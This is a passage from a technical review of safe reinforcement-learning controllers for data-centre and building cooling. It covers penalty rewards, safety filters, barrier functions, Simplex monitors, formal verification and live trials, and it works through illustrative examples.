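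At the time, this showed that RL could learn the task at all. Overheating the rooms does no damage while a policy learns in a simulator, but it can if the policy keeps learning after it is connected to a real plant. Wang and colleagues set out to make that later stage safer. They used EnergyPlus in place of the plant and counted the violations while the policy was still learning. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, an earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, had presented the method for a single hall.

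They first tried the usual approach, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the room leaves a desired range. For one room, the reward is

$$r = \lambda_T e^{-\lambda_1 (T-T_C)^2} - \lambda_P P_{\text{DC}} - \lambda_S\left([T-T_U]^+ + [T_L-T]^+\right) .$$

The first term rewards a temperature $T$ near the target $T_C$, and the second lowers the reward as the data centre's total power $P_{\text{DC}}$ rises. The last term is the penalty. $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the penalty applies only when $T$ is above $T_U$ or below $T_L$. The $\lambda$s are weights.

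The penalty is zero for any action that keeps the room in range, so a policy that has never left the range has no data about the penalty and can only guess what would happen with less airflow. It has to try reducing the airflow, and perhaps many similar actions, before its guess improves. Violations can still be common when the penalty starts well below the safety limit. Wang and colleagues started it 1.5°C from a target of about 21°C, with a safety limit of 32°C. Over 50 simulated days, or 4,800 control steps, at least one policy produced more than 1,000 violations, and some exceeded the limit by more than 15°C.

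The danger to the servers was somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Wang and colleagues measured the temperature on the hot side of the servers, so the 47°C reading is not the temperature of the cold aisle. Even so, the penalty failed to keep the measured temperature within the intended limit.

### Correcting an action before it is sent

Their own method, Safari, first trains the policy to imitate the conventional controller, using that controller's records. In one simulation, policies that started this way reached a stable reward after about 50 days of further learning, compared with about 400 days for policies that started from scratch.

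A safety filter then checks every action. If the heat-balance model predicts that a proposed action $\mu$ will take the room above its limit $\bar T$, the filter replaces it with the solution $\mu'$ of

$$\min_{\mu'}\ \tfrac12\lVert \mu'-\mu\rVert^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad h(\mu',P)\le \bar T ,$$

where $h$ is the predicted temperature. The filter thus makes the smallest change that the model considers safe, and preserves as much as possible of what the policy has learned.

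Take a room with 100 kW of servers, and let $c$ be 1 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. The policy proposes supply air at 22°C and an airflow of 8 kg a second. The air will warm by 100/8 = 12.5 K, to 34.5°C, which is too hot. Cooling the supply air alone would require a change of 2.5°C, and increasing the airflow alone would require another 2 kg a second. If a degree and a kilogram a second count equally, the smallest combined change is about 1.0°C colder and 1.1 kg a second more, which brings the room to 32°C. (The numbers are invented.)

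Wang and colleagues compared several ways to limit violations during 50 days of learning on a simulated water-cooled plant. Four of them each allowed hundreds of violations: penalties alone, a fallback controller that took over only after a violation, a filter with a simplified linear model, and a filter that assumed the room had settled by the end of each 15-minute step. A filter that followed the temperature through the step allowed five violations.

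The simulated servers in that test changed their load only at the start of a step. A harder test used a real six-day record of the load on 4,000 servers, in which the load could rise at any moment. For this test, Wang and colleagues added a version of their method that assumes the load will rise as steeply as it ever did in the first four days of the record. They tested on the remaining two days, which they repeated.

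| Controller | Total power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyPlus built-in | 110.7 | not given | not given |
| RL with penalties | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| RL with filter, load assumed constant | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| RL with filter, steepest recorded rise assumed | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

The most cautious version removed nearly all the violations and saved 25.7% of the data centre's power, compared with 28.2% with penalties alone. Eighteen violations remained, and a load that rose faster than any in those four days could cause more.

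The simulation makes the results look better than a real plant's would. The filter predicts temperatures with the same type of well-mixed room equation that EnergyPlus uses to generate them, so its model was bound to be nearly right, apart from the slower response of the cooling machinery. A real room has hot spots and leaks that the equation omits. When Wang and colleagues moved to the fluid-dynamics hall, they again derived the filter's model from the simulation they tested it on.

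None of these policies controlled a real plant, and their savings also depend on the controller they were compared with. The built-in controller adjusted only the temperature of the supply air, while the policy adjusted the airflow as well. Much of the saving came from the servers rather than the cooling plant, because colder supply air slowed the servers' own fans in the simulation. In tests with penalties alone, server power fell by more than 20%. That figure depends on a formula for server power that Wang and colleagues took from the 2018 testbed, and servers that respond less to air temperature would save less. In the fluid-dynamics hall, the saving was about 14% compared with a PID controller.

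### Larger plants and changing limits

*LC-Opt* applies the same kind of test to liquid cooling. Its simulator extends a model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system and lets policies control the coolant's temperature and flow, the valves to groups of servers, and the cooling towers. In a small five-cabinet configuration, the best set of learned controllers kept the server groups between 20 and 40°C 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a rule-based controller. Average cooling-tower power fell from 237 to 207 kW.

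*LC-Opt* then tested the policy on larger plants without retraining it. With 10 to 25 cabinets, the servers stayed in range 86 to 96% of the time under the policy, compared with 68 to 83% under the rules. At 15 cabinets, the policy used more power than the rules, 561 kW against 549 kW. The training algorithm also mattered, as another common one reached 84.3% in the best arrangement tried, compared with 95.6%.

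The rule-based controller is a weak baseline because it leaves its servers out of range almost a quarter of the time. The researchers adapted it from a guideline that was not written specifically for data centres. They also report that the Frontier model has been validated against the real cooling system, but they added the valve control for the benchmark, so the validation alone cannot cover it. No *LC-Opt* policy has controlled a real plant. The researchers plan to start with a small physical test bed, then move to shadow mode in a working data centre, and then to limited control of non-critical equipment.

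Real data centres also change after a policy has been trained, as operators install servers and customers negotiate new temperature limits. In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that takes the number of servers and the temperature limits as inputs and produces the weights of a new policy without further learning. A language model writes the reward function beforehand.

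In a 40-day simulation, the temperature limits changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. DCoPilot's average excursions beyond the limits stayed below 0.1°C. A method that had to retrain its policy after each change took about ten days to do so, with excursions of up to 4°C. In a simpler comparison, though, PID programs written by a language model came close to DCoPilot on temperature, with average excursions of 0.05 to 0.36°C against 0.01 to 0.19°C. They did worse on humidity and, in most tasks, on efficiency.

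DCoPilot has run only in a simulator built from models fitted to operating data. Li and colleagues expect problems in a real data centre from sensor noise and from differences between the simulator and the plant in airflow, heat transfer and how long equipment takes to respond. The method works only within the range of conditions it was trained on, and only when the layout of the plant stays the same.

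### When a policy exploits the reward or the model

A test in *LC-Opt* shows that a policy can earn a higher reward while cooling the servers less effectively. A learned controller ran the cooling towers, while fixed rules ran everything near the servers. The controller's reward depended only on the towers' power, with no term for server temperature. Tower power fell by 12%, from 237 to 208 kW, which raised the reward, but the share of time that the server groups spent in their temperature range fell from 77% to 45%.

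The reward did nothing to discourage this. Training with the same reward but a different algorithm produced the policy mentioned earlier that increased tower power. That policy kept the servers in range 79% of the time but scored worse on the reward, so anyone who compared the two only on reward and energy would have installed the wrong controller.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with the rewards their language model wrote. They normally train trial policies at the highest and lowest temperature limits and server counts, then give the results to the language model so it can improve the reward. Without those results, the average excursion in one group of tasks rose from 0.01 to 1.42°C.

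An error in the simulator is harder to notice, because the policy does save energy inside the simulator. In DCVerse, the platform of Zhang and colleagues, the simulated savings were small enough that a small error could account for them. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08% compared with conventional rules, and one that could also change the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. The second policy chose colder water, which made the chillers work harder but let the pumps move less water. Both policies kept the air entering the servers at 18 to 27°C and 30 to 60% humidity throughout the test.

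Suppose the plant draws 1,000 kW, of which the chillers take 600. Controlling the water temperature then adds about 10 kW to the saving. If the twin underestimates chiller power at the colder setting by 2%, the chillers really draw 12 kW more than predicted, and the colder water wastes energy. The policy would keep choosing it all the same. Errors that affect both controllers equally cancel out in the comparison, but an error that grows as the water gets colder does not. (The power figures are invented, but the twin's average error for the whole plant, 1.9%, is almost half the total saving.)

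DCVerse is also meant to simulate each action in the twin before sending it to the plant, correct it if it breaks a limit and, if the operator wishes, show it to an expert. This check would not catch the mistake in the example, because it relies on the same twin. Zhang and colleagues measured their savings in the twin and report no control of the plant itself, although they describe their case study as one on a real-world cooling system.

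### Breaking the simulated plant on purpose

The tests described so far changed the load, the limits or the size of the plant, with all sensors and machines working. *LC-Opt* lists a wider range of weather as future work. A simulator is also the obvious place to test equipment failures, since operators won't stop a fan in a full server room to test a policy.

A hand calculation of one such failure shows why the test is worth running. Wang and colleagues' filter assumes that the airflow equals its setpoint. Suppose three fans together supply 9 kg of air a second at 21°C to a room with 90 kW of servers. The air warms by 10 K to 31°C, which is under the limit. If one fan stops, the airflow falls to 6 kg a second, the air warms by 15 K, and the room settles at 36°C.

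The filter still calculates with 9 kg a second. In a room containing 600 kg of air, its model expects the temperature to fall from 36°C back towards 31°C within a few minutes, and predicts an average of about 31.4°C over the next quarter of an hour. It approves the action. Fifteen minutes later the room is still at 36°C, and the filter approves the action again. (The example ignores heat stored in the equipment.)

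A temperature sensor that reads too low, whether because it has drifted or because someone has tampered with the reading, can hide overheating from the fallback controller as well. A fault test should therefore cover the filter and the fallback controller along with the policy, and let the simulated plant differ from the model inside the filter. As a last defence that depends less on prediction, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the temperature every second or so and starting a spare cooling unit when the room comes close to its limit.

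### Does a simulator-trained policy work in a real plant?

Zhan and colleagues, who ran their own policies in working server rooms, hold that policies trained in a simulator are hardly deployable. Theory offers little reassurance on this point. Zhang and colleagues cite a bound for a cautious kind of simulator, one that treats poorly known conditions as failures. If the simulation and the plant start in the same conditions, the bound is

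$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{plant}}(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

The left side is how much better the policy $\pi$ performs in the simulator than in the plant. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference, over all conditions and actions, between the simulator's probabilities and the true probabilities of what happens next.

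With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the right side is $19{,}800\,R_{\max}\,\alpha$. Total reward must lie between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $+100\,R_{\max}$, so the bound rules out no possible result once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1%. Because $\alpha$ is the worst case, one badly modelled part of the plant's behaviour is enough to push it above that level.

Meta had more encouraging results with a policy trained in a physics-based simulator of its data centres, which cool their servers with outside air. Starting from conditions in the historical records, the software tried different actions in the simulator, kept those with the best reward and trained the policy to reproduce them. In 2021 Meta let the policy directly control the supply airflow setpoint in one data-centre region. Over the next couple of years, according to the company's 2024 account, fan energy fell by 20%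 and water use by 4% on average. Conditions stayed within specification throughout the temperature profile that Meta published. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

So simulator-trained policies can be deployed, at least for a task as limited as this one. The policy set a single number, while the building management system continued to keep temperature and humidity within fixed limits. The change in operation may also have been small, because fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow and a 20% saving therefore requires only about 7% less air. If the change was small, the simulator had to be accurate only near the plant's usual operating conditions. Zhan and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to a policy that controls a dozen setpoints and moves them far from their usual values.

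Meta's account does not compare the measured savings with what the simulator had predicted, so it does not show how large the simulator gap was. Another operator would need that comparison to judge how far to trust a similar simulator. The account also does not explain how the company calculated the savings, although it compares the policy's airflow with the setpoint from the original rules and notes that airflow savings convert easily into fan energy. It does not mention any equipment failures during the pilot.

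## What can be proved about a policy or the checks around it

A proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a simulator test covers only the weather, workloads and faults that engineers put into it. The proof's value to an operator depends on exactly what it proves and whether the real plant satisfies the assumptions.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

Many methods for safe RL limit violations only on average. A typical constraint is

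$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} v_t\right] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if a reading is outside its limit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the constraint sounds strict, but 0.1% of a year is almost nine hours, and those hours may come in a row. The average also runs over everything that might happen. A policy that keeps 999 server rooms perfectly cool and overheats one room all year satisfies the constraint too.

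A policy that maximises its reward also tends to use up the whole allowance. Rawat gives a small worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), where a policy decides when to replace an engine and has a budget for replacements. The best policy that always acts the same way in the same condition never replaces the engine and scores 3.45. The best policy overall replaces a worn engine with a probability of 0.41, uses the whole budget and scores 4.67. If warm air saves energy, a cooling policy with an average limit on warm air would likewise tend to run up to that limit.

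Limits on an average suit damage that builds up slowly. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* (2014) describes ASHRAE's method for estimating server failures, which weights each hour of the year by the failure rate at that hour's temperature. In an example for Boise, Idaho, the many cool hours more than offset the hot ones, and the total is 91% of the failures expected at a constant 20°C. But cool hours can't offset an afternoon hot enough to shut the servers down, so preventing a shutdown requires a limit that holds at every step.

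*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods by whether they can guarantee that a policy respects a limit. Penalties, and Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the size of the penalty during training, only encourage the policy to do so. Methods that correct or block individual actions can guarantee it in theory, but Su and colleagues add that a plant may still break the limit if it differs from the model used in the theory.

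### A guarantee relative to a trusted controller

Most plants already have a controller that the operator trusts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use such a controller as the standard for a new policy. In their method, each step has a cost, such as the number of degrees above a limit. If $J_h$ is the policy's total cost up to step $h$, and $J_h^{\dagger}$ is the total that the trusted controller would have had, the method guarantees

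$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)J_h^{\dagger} + hb$$

at every step of every run, including the first runs, when the policy has learned almost nothing. The operator chooses $\lambda$ and $b$, which set how much worse than the trusted controller the policy may be.

The difficulty is that the trusted controller isn't running, so nobody can observe its cost. Yang and colleagues calculate a bound on it from how far the policy's actions have departed from the ones the trusted controller would have chosen. At each step, the policy's action $a_h$ must satisfy

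$$\Gamma_h\,\lVert a_h-\pi^{\dagger}(x_h)\rVert \le D_h ,$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}(x_h)$ is the trusted controller's choice in the present state. $\Gamma_h$ bounds how much harm a departure can do now and later, and $D_h$ is the remaining allowance. If the policy proposes something further away, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted action. Small departures leave more allowance for later.

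Suppose the cost in a server room is the number of degrees above 27°C in each five-minute step, the allowance added per step, $b$, is 0.1, and the trusted controller never exceeds 27°C. After a day without violations, the allowance is 28.8 degree-steps, so the room could be almost 10 K too hot for a quarter of an hour without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee holds at every step, but it limits the total cost so far, not the temperature. Setting $b$ to zero prevents this, but if the cost can be zero, the algorithm then has to copy the trusted controller until that controller exceeds the limit itself.

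Calculating $\Gamma_h$ requires bounds on how sharply the plant can respond to a change in action and on how fast a disturbance fades under the trusted controller. The guarantee holds only if these bounds are correct, and looser bounds leave the policy less freedom. Stopping a chiller changes a cooling plant abruptly, so bounds loose enough to be safe might leave the policy little freedom to stop one.

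Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost compared with an unrestricted policy. Part of that loss does not shrink with further learning, because the best unrestricted policy may violate the guarantee. They tested the method on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, where it always met the guarantee. Cooling appears in the paper only as a motivating example.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

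Luo and colleagues' controller for commercial buildings had a simpler safety filter, which kept a candidate action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of its ten networks, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among them, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

If the limit is 45°F, the average prediction is 44.2°F and $\alpha$ is 1, the filter keeps the action when the standard deviation is 0.5°F (a sum of 44.7°F) and rejects it when the standard deviation is 1.0°F (a sum of 45.2°F). With $\alpha$ raised to 2, the filter would reject the action in the first case too, because 44.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 45.2.

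If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the water would exceed its 45°F limit after about 5% of such decisions, or about 16 times a day in a plant that made 288 of them daily. But $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree, which can be far smaller than their error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns against treating this spread as a calibrated error interval.

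The networks share their design and their data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) considers $k$ models whose errors each have variance $s^2$, with correlation $\rho$ between any two. The variance of their average's error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right),$$

while the variance among the models is only $s^2(1-\rho)$ on average. Suppose ten networks have typical errors of 2°F with a correlation of 0.9. Their average is then typically wrong by 1.9°F, but they differ from one another by only 0.6°F. The filter adds 0.6 to 44.2, gets 44.8°F and approves an action that could easily produce water at 46°F. With perfect correlation, the filter would add nothing at all.

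Recent experiments on learned models of simulated objects and robots suggest that disagreement is most useful near the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when actions resembled those of the policy that generated the data, and 0.03 when actions were random. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.58 in a robot model, even among predictions made equally far ahead. But the size of the disagreement did not match the size of the error, which matters because the filter adds the disagreement directly to a temperature.

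*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) has the most relevant result for equipment failures. In its tests, something the model could not see pushed a simulated block. Disagreement flagged 6% of the disturbed runs, barely more than the 5% of ordinary runs it flagged by mistake. Comparing the prediction with what happened flagged 85%. A pump that fails between two readings creates the same problem for a cooling model. The comparison can detect the failure only after it has affected the plant, so it can trigger a fallback controller but can't stop the first bad command.

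### Shields, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A plant's readings can be safe at the next step even if the plant has no way to stay safe afterwards. Several methods from control theory address this by proving properties of the plant's future behaviour.

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance, usually from a simplified model with a finite number of states. It blocks any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. Suppose a plant has two running chillers that can each remove 600 kW, and a stopped chiller takes 12 minutes to restart. The heat load is 550 kW and could rise by 100 kW in that time. One chiller is enough now, but the shield blocks stopping the other because the load could reach 650 kW before the stopped chiller is running again. The proof holds as long as the load cannot rise faster than the model assumes.

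A control barrier function handles continuous quantities such as temperature. Engineers define a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and require every action to satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) ,$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For a room with a limit of 27°C, $h$ can be $27-T$. With $\eta$ at 0.25, a room at 25°C may warm to 25.5°C in the next step, but a room at 26.6°C may warm only to 26.7°C. The margin shrinks by at most a quarter each time, so it never becomes negative. A filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the condition.

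The proof is one line long, but it holds only if a suitable action exists at every step. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding a valid $h$ as the main challenge. In the room, $27-T$ is not valid if the servers' load can jump while the fans are already at full speed. Engineers would have to include spare fan capacity in $h$, so that some is always kept in reserve.

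The filter also has to predict the next state. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, made this prediction with a model learned from data. They added a margin large enough to cover the model's error in 95% of steps, measured on data from the policy that produced the training data. When they trained new policies on simulated quadrotor drones, the margin covered the error in as few as 3% of steps.

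The cause was that the first policy had varied its actions very little, the same problem that makes ordinary plant records uninformative. The model got the direction of one motor's effect wrong. Larger random variations in the training data raised coverage to between 88 and 96%. Recomputing the margin on the new policy's data also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large.

Poor coverage does not always lead to a violation. Kushwaha and Biron prove that the model's error matters only when the policy is close to a limit. A cautious policy may therefore stay safe even with an inaccurate filter. But a cooling policy that saves energy by running just under its limits needs the margin to hold at almost every step.

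Kushwaha and Biron propose a guarantee that does not depend on the model. They freeze the policy and its filter, run them through fresh episodes, and use the number of failures to bound the probability of an unsafe episode. Of 120 policies trained by other methods, 78 passed without the filter and 114 passed with it. The bound is statistical and applies to conditions like those in the test. The number of runs needed to bound the probability of a rare failure in a real plant is a separate problem.

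Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller brings the plant back towards normal operation. The function measures the distance from normal and has to fall at every step. For a room that should be at 22°C, they might use $V=(T-22)^2$ and prove that a certain controller reduces $V$ whenever the room is between 18 and 26°C. If that controller takes over at 25°C, the room will never get warmer than that. The set of conditions where the proof holds is the controller's region of attraction. The controller might still recover a room at 26.5°C, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

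### Handing control back in time

The Simplex architecture uses such a region to decide when a learned controller has to give up control. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches to the fallback before the plant leaves the region from which the fallback can recover it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces the idea to Sha (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers and update control software safely.

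The monitor can be very simple. In a server room, it could compare the cold-aisle temperature with

$$T_{\text{switch}} = u - \tau\,\frac{P-Q}{C} ,$$

where $u$ is the limit, $\tau$ is the time needed to restore cooling, $P$ is the servers' heat, $Q$ is the heat still being removed and $C$ is the room's heat capacity. The illustrative room from the first section has 1 MW of servers and warms by 3 K a minute if cooling stops. If restoring cooling takes two minutes, the room warms by 6 K in that time. To stay under 27°C, the monitor has to hand over control at 21°C. Checking the temperature only every ten seconds adds another half a degree to the margin, and a sensor that may read half a degree low adds as much again.

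This rule would give up a large energy saving, because the learned controller could use only the lowest third of ASHRAE's recommended range. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that chillers use about 3.5% less power for every degree the water setpoint rises. If the water has to be six degrees colder along with the air, the plant forgoes a saving of about a fifth of chiller power. Where chillers take 60% of the cooling power, that is about 12% of total cooling power, roughly three times what the better DCVerse policy saved in its digital twin. An older survey, *Green Data Centers* (2016), estimates that each degree saves 2 to 5% of energy, which leads to a similar conclusion.

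The rule also can't restart pumps that have lost power. In an example by Lin and colleagues, a chiller takes 12 minutes to restart. With that delay, the formula puts the handover temperature at −9°C. Backup power in the example restarts the fans and pumps after one minute, and cold water already in the pipes absorbs much of the heat until the chiller is running. The simulated room exceeds its allowable temperature only marginally for about three minutes, but then stays unacceptably hot until about 17 minutes after the power failure.

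Extra equipment protects better against a complete stop in cooling than a colder room does. Upsite reports a Dell study that compared supply air at 18 and 25°C. In a sparsely filled room, the colder air gave staff another 45 seconds before the servers' air reached 35°C. In a room with three times the power per square metre, it added only two or three seconds. Putting the fans on battery power in a fairly dense room extended the time from ten seconds to five minutes.

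If batteries and stored water handle a complete stop, the monitor can use a much smaller margin. Suppose the worst remaining fault leaves the plant removing 95% of the heat. The example room then warms by 0.3 K in two minutes, and the monitor can wait until 26.7°C before acting. The proof then covers only that fault and milder ones.

These figures apply to rooms cooled by air. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), air cooling is no longer practical for racks above about 35 kW, and a current rack of AI processors can draw more than 120 kW. A monitor for such a rack would have to track the coolant's temperature and flow and act within seconds.

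Knowing the fallback controller better can also recover some of the lost savings. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers have estimated the region of attraction. Their monitor for mobile robots chooses between several fallback controllers and recalculates the safe region as conditions change. It kept the robots safe when the researchers introduced faults. A cooling plant's monitor could similarly allow a warmer room while a spare chiller is already running.

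### Verifying the neural network itself

Formal verification of a neural network checks whether its output stays within a given set for every input in a given range. The range contains infinitely many inputs, so they cannot all be tested individually. Verification software instead calculates bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer.

Suppose a tiny network has inputs $a$, between 1 and 2, and $b$, between 0 and 1. Its one hidden unit computes $z=\max(0,\,2a-b)$, and its output is $z-2a$. Taken separately, $z$ is between 1 and 4 and $2a$ is between 2 and 4, so the output must be between −3 and 2. This range is correct but wider than necessary, because $2a-b$ is always positive here, which makes the output $-b$, between −1 and 0. If the output must stay below 1, the network is safe, but the first calculation can't prove it.

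Verifiers tighten the bounds by dividing the input range into smaller parts, or by analysing the case where a unit is on separately from the case where it is off. With $n$ units there can be up to $2^n$ cases. An early landmark, in 2017, was the verification of properties of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Tools can now handle far larger networks when checking only small changes to a single input, such as one photograph.

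A result of this kind concerns only the network's commands. To prove something about temperatures, engineers need reachability analysis, which combines the network with a model of the plant. The software starts from a set of possible states, calculates every command the policy might give, and applies the plant model with every permitted disturbance to obtain the set of possible next states. It repeats this for each step of the period analysed. If none of these sets includes a forbidden temperature, the policy is safe in the model for that period.

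Suppose the illustrative room starts between 24 and 25°C, and the analysis can prove only that cooling always stays within 50 kW of the heat load. The range of possible temperatures then widens by 0.15 K a minute in each direction. After ten minutes it is 22.5 to 26.5°C, which is still safe. After 14 minutes its upper end passes the 27°C limit, and the proof fails. The real policy would probably have responded to the warming by then, but an analysis that keeps only the bounds no longer tracks how cooling depends on temperature.

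Closed-loop proofs still cover much smaller systems than proofs about networks alone. The usual test problems have about a dozen state variables or fewer. Luo and colleagues used ten networks, each with 62 inputs and 25 outputs. Every output had two hidden layers of 128 units, so each network had at least 6,400 hidden units. A proof about their policy would have to cover all ten networks and the search through candidate actions. Luo and colleagues also had no detailed simulator of the plant to put in the loop.

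One way to reduce the problem is to analyse only the next few seconds or minutes from the plant's present state and repeat the analysis while the plant runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites RusTReach, which does this for a learned navigation policy. A cooling plant changes more slowly than a vehicle, so it would leave more time for the calculation, but the software would still need a correct model of the plant.

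### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to check, such as a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the room is above 21°C, and each path through the tests ends in one command. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) trained trees to imitate RL policies and verified the trees on small problems, including a simplified version of the video game Pong. It left open whether software could repair the errors that verification found.

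An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, applied the idea to heating and cooling. They started with a controller that searched at random for good setpoints using a learned model of the building. In the same weather, it sometimes set the heating to 15°C and sometimes to 22°C. They ran the search repeatedly for many situations close to those in the building's records, took the most frequent setpoint in each, and fitted a decision tree to the results. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and the one for Tucson had 1,646.

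Each leaf applies to a definite range of inputs, so software can check every leaf. An and colleagues required that the setpoint be below the room's temperature whenever the room was too warm, and above it whenever the room was too cold. Every leaf in the Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed the rule for cold rooms, and the software repaired them by changing their setpoints to the middle of the comfort range.

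In a simulated January, the trees saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's standard controller. An earlier learned controller saved 130 and 33 kWh. Verification did not increase energy use in this test, perhaps because taking the most frequent answer also removed the random search's worst choices.

The proof establishes that the controller signals for heat when the room is cold, but not that the room will become warm, because that also depends on the heater and the weather. For rooms already in the comfort range, An and colleagues only estimated the chance of staying there, using the learned building model. The estimates were 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson.

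They argue that checking one 15-minute step ahead is equivalent to checking any number of steps. A one-step check can identify the states from which a violation follows immediately, but it does not give the probability of staying comfortable for longer. If each step independently had a 5.4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in five hours (20 steps) would be 67%. Successive steps in a real building are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the 94.6% one-step success rate alone.

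An operator could also enforce the two proved rules without a tree. A few lines of code could compare any policy's setpoint with the room's temperature and correct the setpoint if it pointed the wrong way.

### Is it enough to verify the checker?

The strongest argument for verifying the checker instead of the policy is that the checker is small, as those few lines of code show, and stays the same when the policy changes. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so a proof about the networks would have needed redoing daily, while a proof about a fixed monitor and fallback controller would have remained valid. Google's data centres check commands twice, before sending them and again at the plant.

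The argument is convincing for action constraints, which a correct program can enforce on any policy. A proof about temperatures and flows has to assume that the checker's plant model is correct, its sensors work, its list of limits is complete, and the fallback controller can still return the plant to a safe state.

The drone experiments show that a learned plant model can fail badly when a new policy moves away from the old data. A simple heat balance is easier to trust because engineers can inspect it and choose pessimistic values for the load and the cooling capacity. Those values make the margin larger, as in the server room, so relying on a weaker assumption uses more energy.

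Luo and colleagues had a good deal of trouble with sensors. Some were stuck on one value, some jumped suddenly, and some reported in different units from the limits used to check them. When a recent reading was missing, the software could use an earlier one. If a sensor is stuck at 22°C, a verified monitor will follow its specification and classify a room at 35°C as safe.

Adding more sensors of the same type helps only if they fail independently. *GURU* reports that the main worry about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants' digital control systems is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. The same reasoning applies to ten networks trained on one data set. A monitor is more independent if it has its own sensors and a physical model not derived from the policy's training data.

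The list of limits needs as much care as the code. One limit in the commercial buildings was a formula with two minimums and a maximum that used sensor readings as well as values the facility managers could change. A program can implement such a formula perfectly and still enforce the wrong limit. If the list omits spare chiller capacity, a verified checker will let the policy use it up.

The least certain assumption may be that the fallback controller can take over safely. In most cooling plants it is the old rule-based program, which operators trust because of its record, not because anyone has proved it correct. That record comes from conditions the program created, with its usual margins and number of machines running. A learned controller may hand over control when the room is warmer and one chiller is stopped, which the old program has rarely or never had to handle. Engineers can forbid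 such situations, which increases energy use, or test the handover from them, first in a simulator and then, carefully, in the plant.

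## Live trials in data centres and commercial cooling plants

A live trial exposes a policy to real pumps, sensors and staff, and to real handovers between the new controller and the old one. It also puts working equipment at risk before anyone knows whether the policy is safe, so much of the trial's design is meant to limit the harm the policy can do. Three teams have described such trials in detail. A Google team ran one on a large server floor. Researchers from Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane ran another in two commercial plants. The third team ran its trial in a Chinese data centre.

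### Exploring on a working server floor

Lazic and colleagues, whose paper of 2018 is the oldest of the three, began with a model in which no command had any effect. The floor had many dozens of air handlers. For three hours the software moved every fan and valve at random, changing each setting $u$ every 30 seconds to

$$u_{t+1}=\max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t)\bigr) ,$$

where $v_t$ is a random number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Suppose a fan may run at 40 to 80% of full speed and $\Delta$ is 2 percentage points. After ten minutes it will typically be about 5 points from where it started, and it can never leave the range. (The numbers are invented.)

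The range for each setting came from historical records, which gave limited protection. A fan speed of 40%, for example, may have been safe only because the servers nearby were idle or the neighbouring fans were running fast. Random movement makes it unlikely that all the fans near one rack will slow down together, but the formula doesn't prevent it. A conference reviewer of the paper by Lazic and colleagues asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The published version describes only the limits on range and step size, although the floor's ordinary alarms were presumably still running.

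Three hours was enough because the model was very simple. It predicted the temperatures and pressures $x$ from the previous two and a half minutes:

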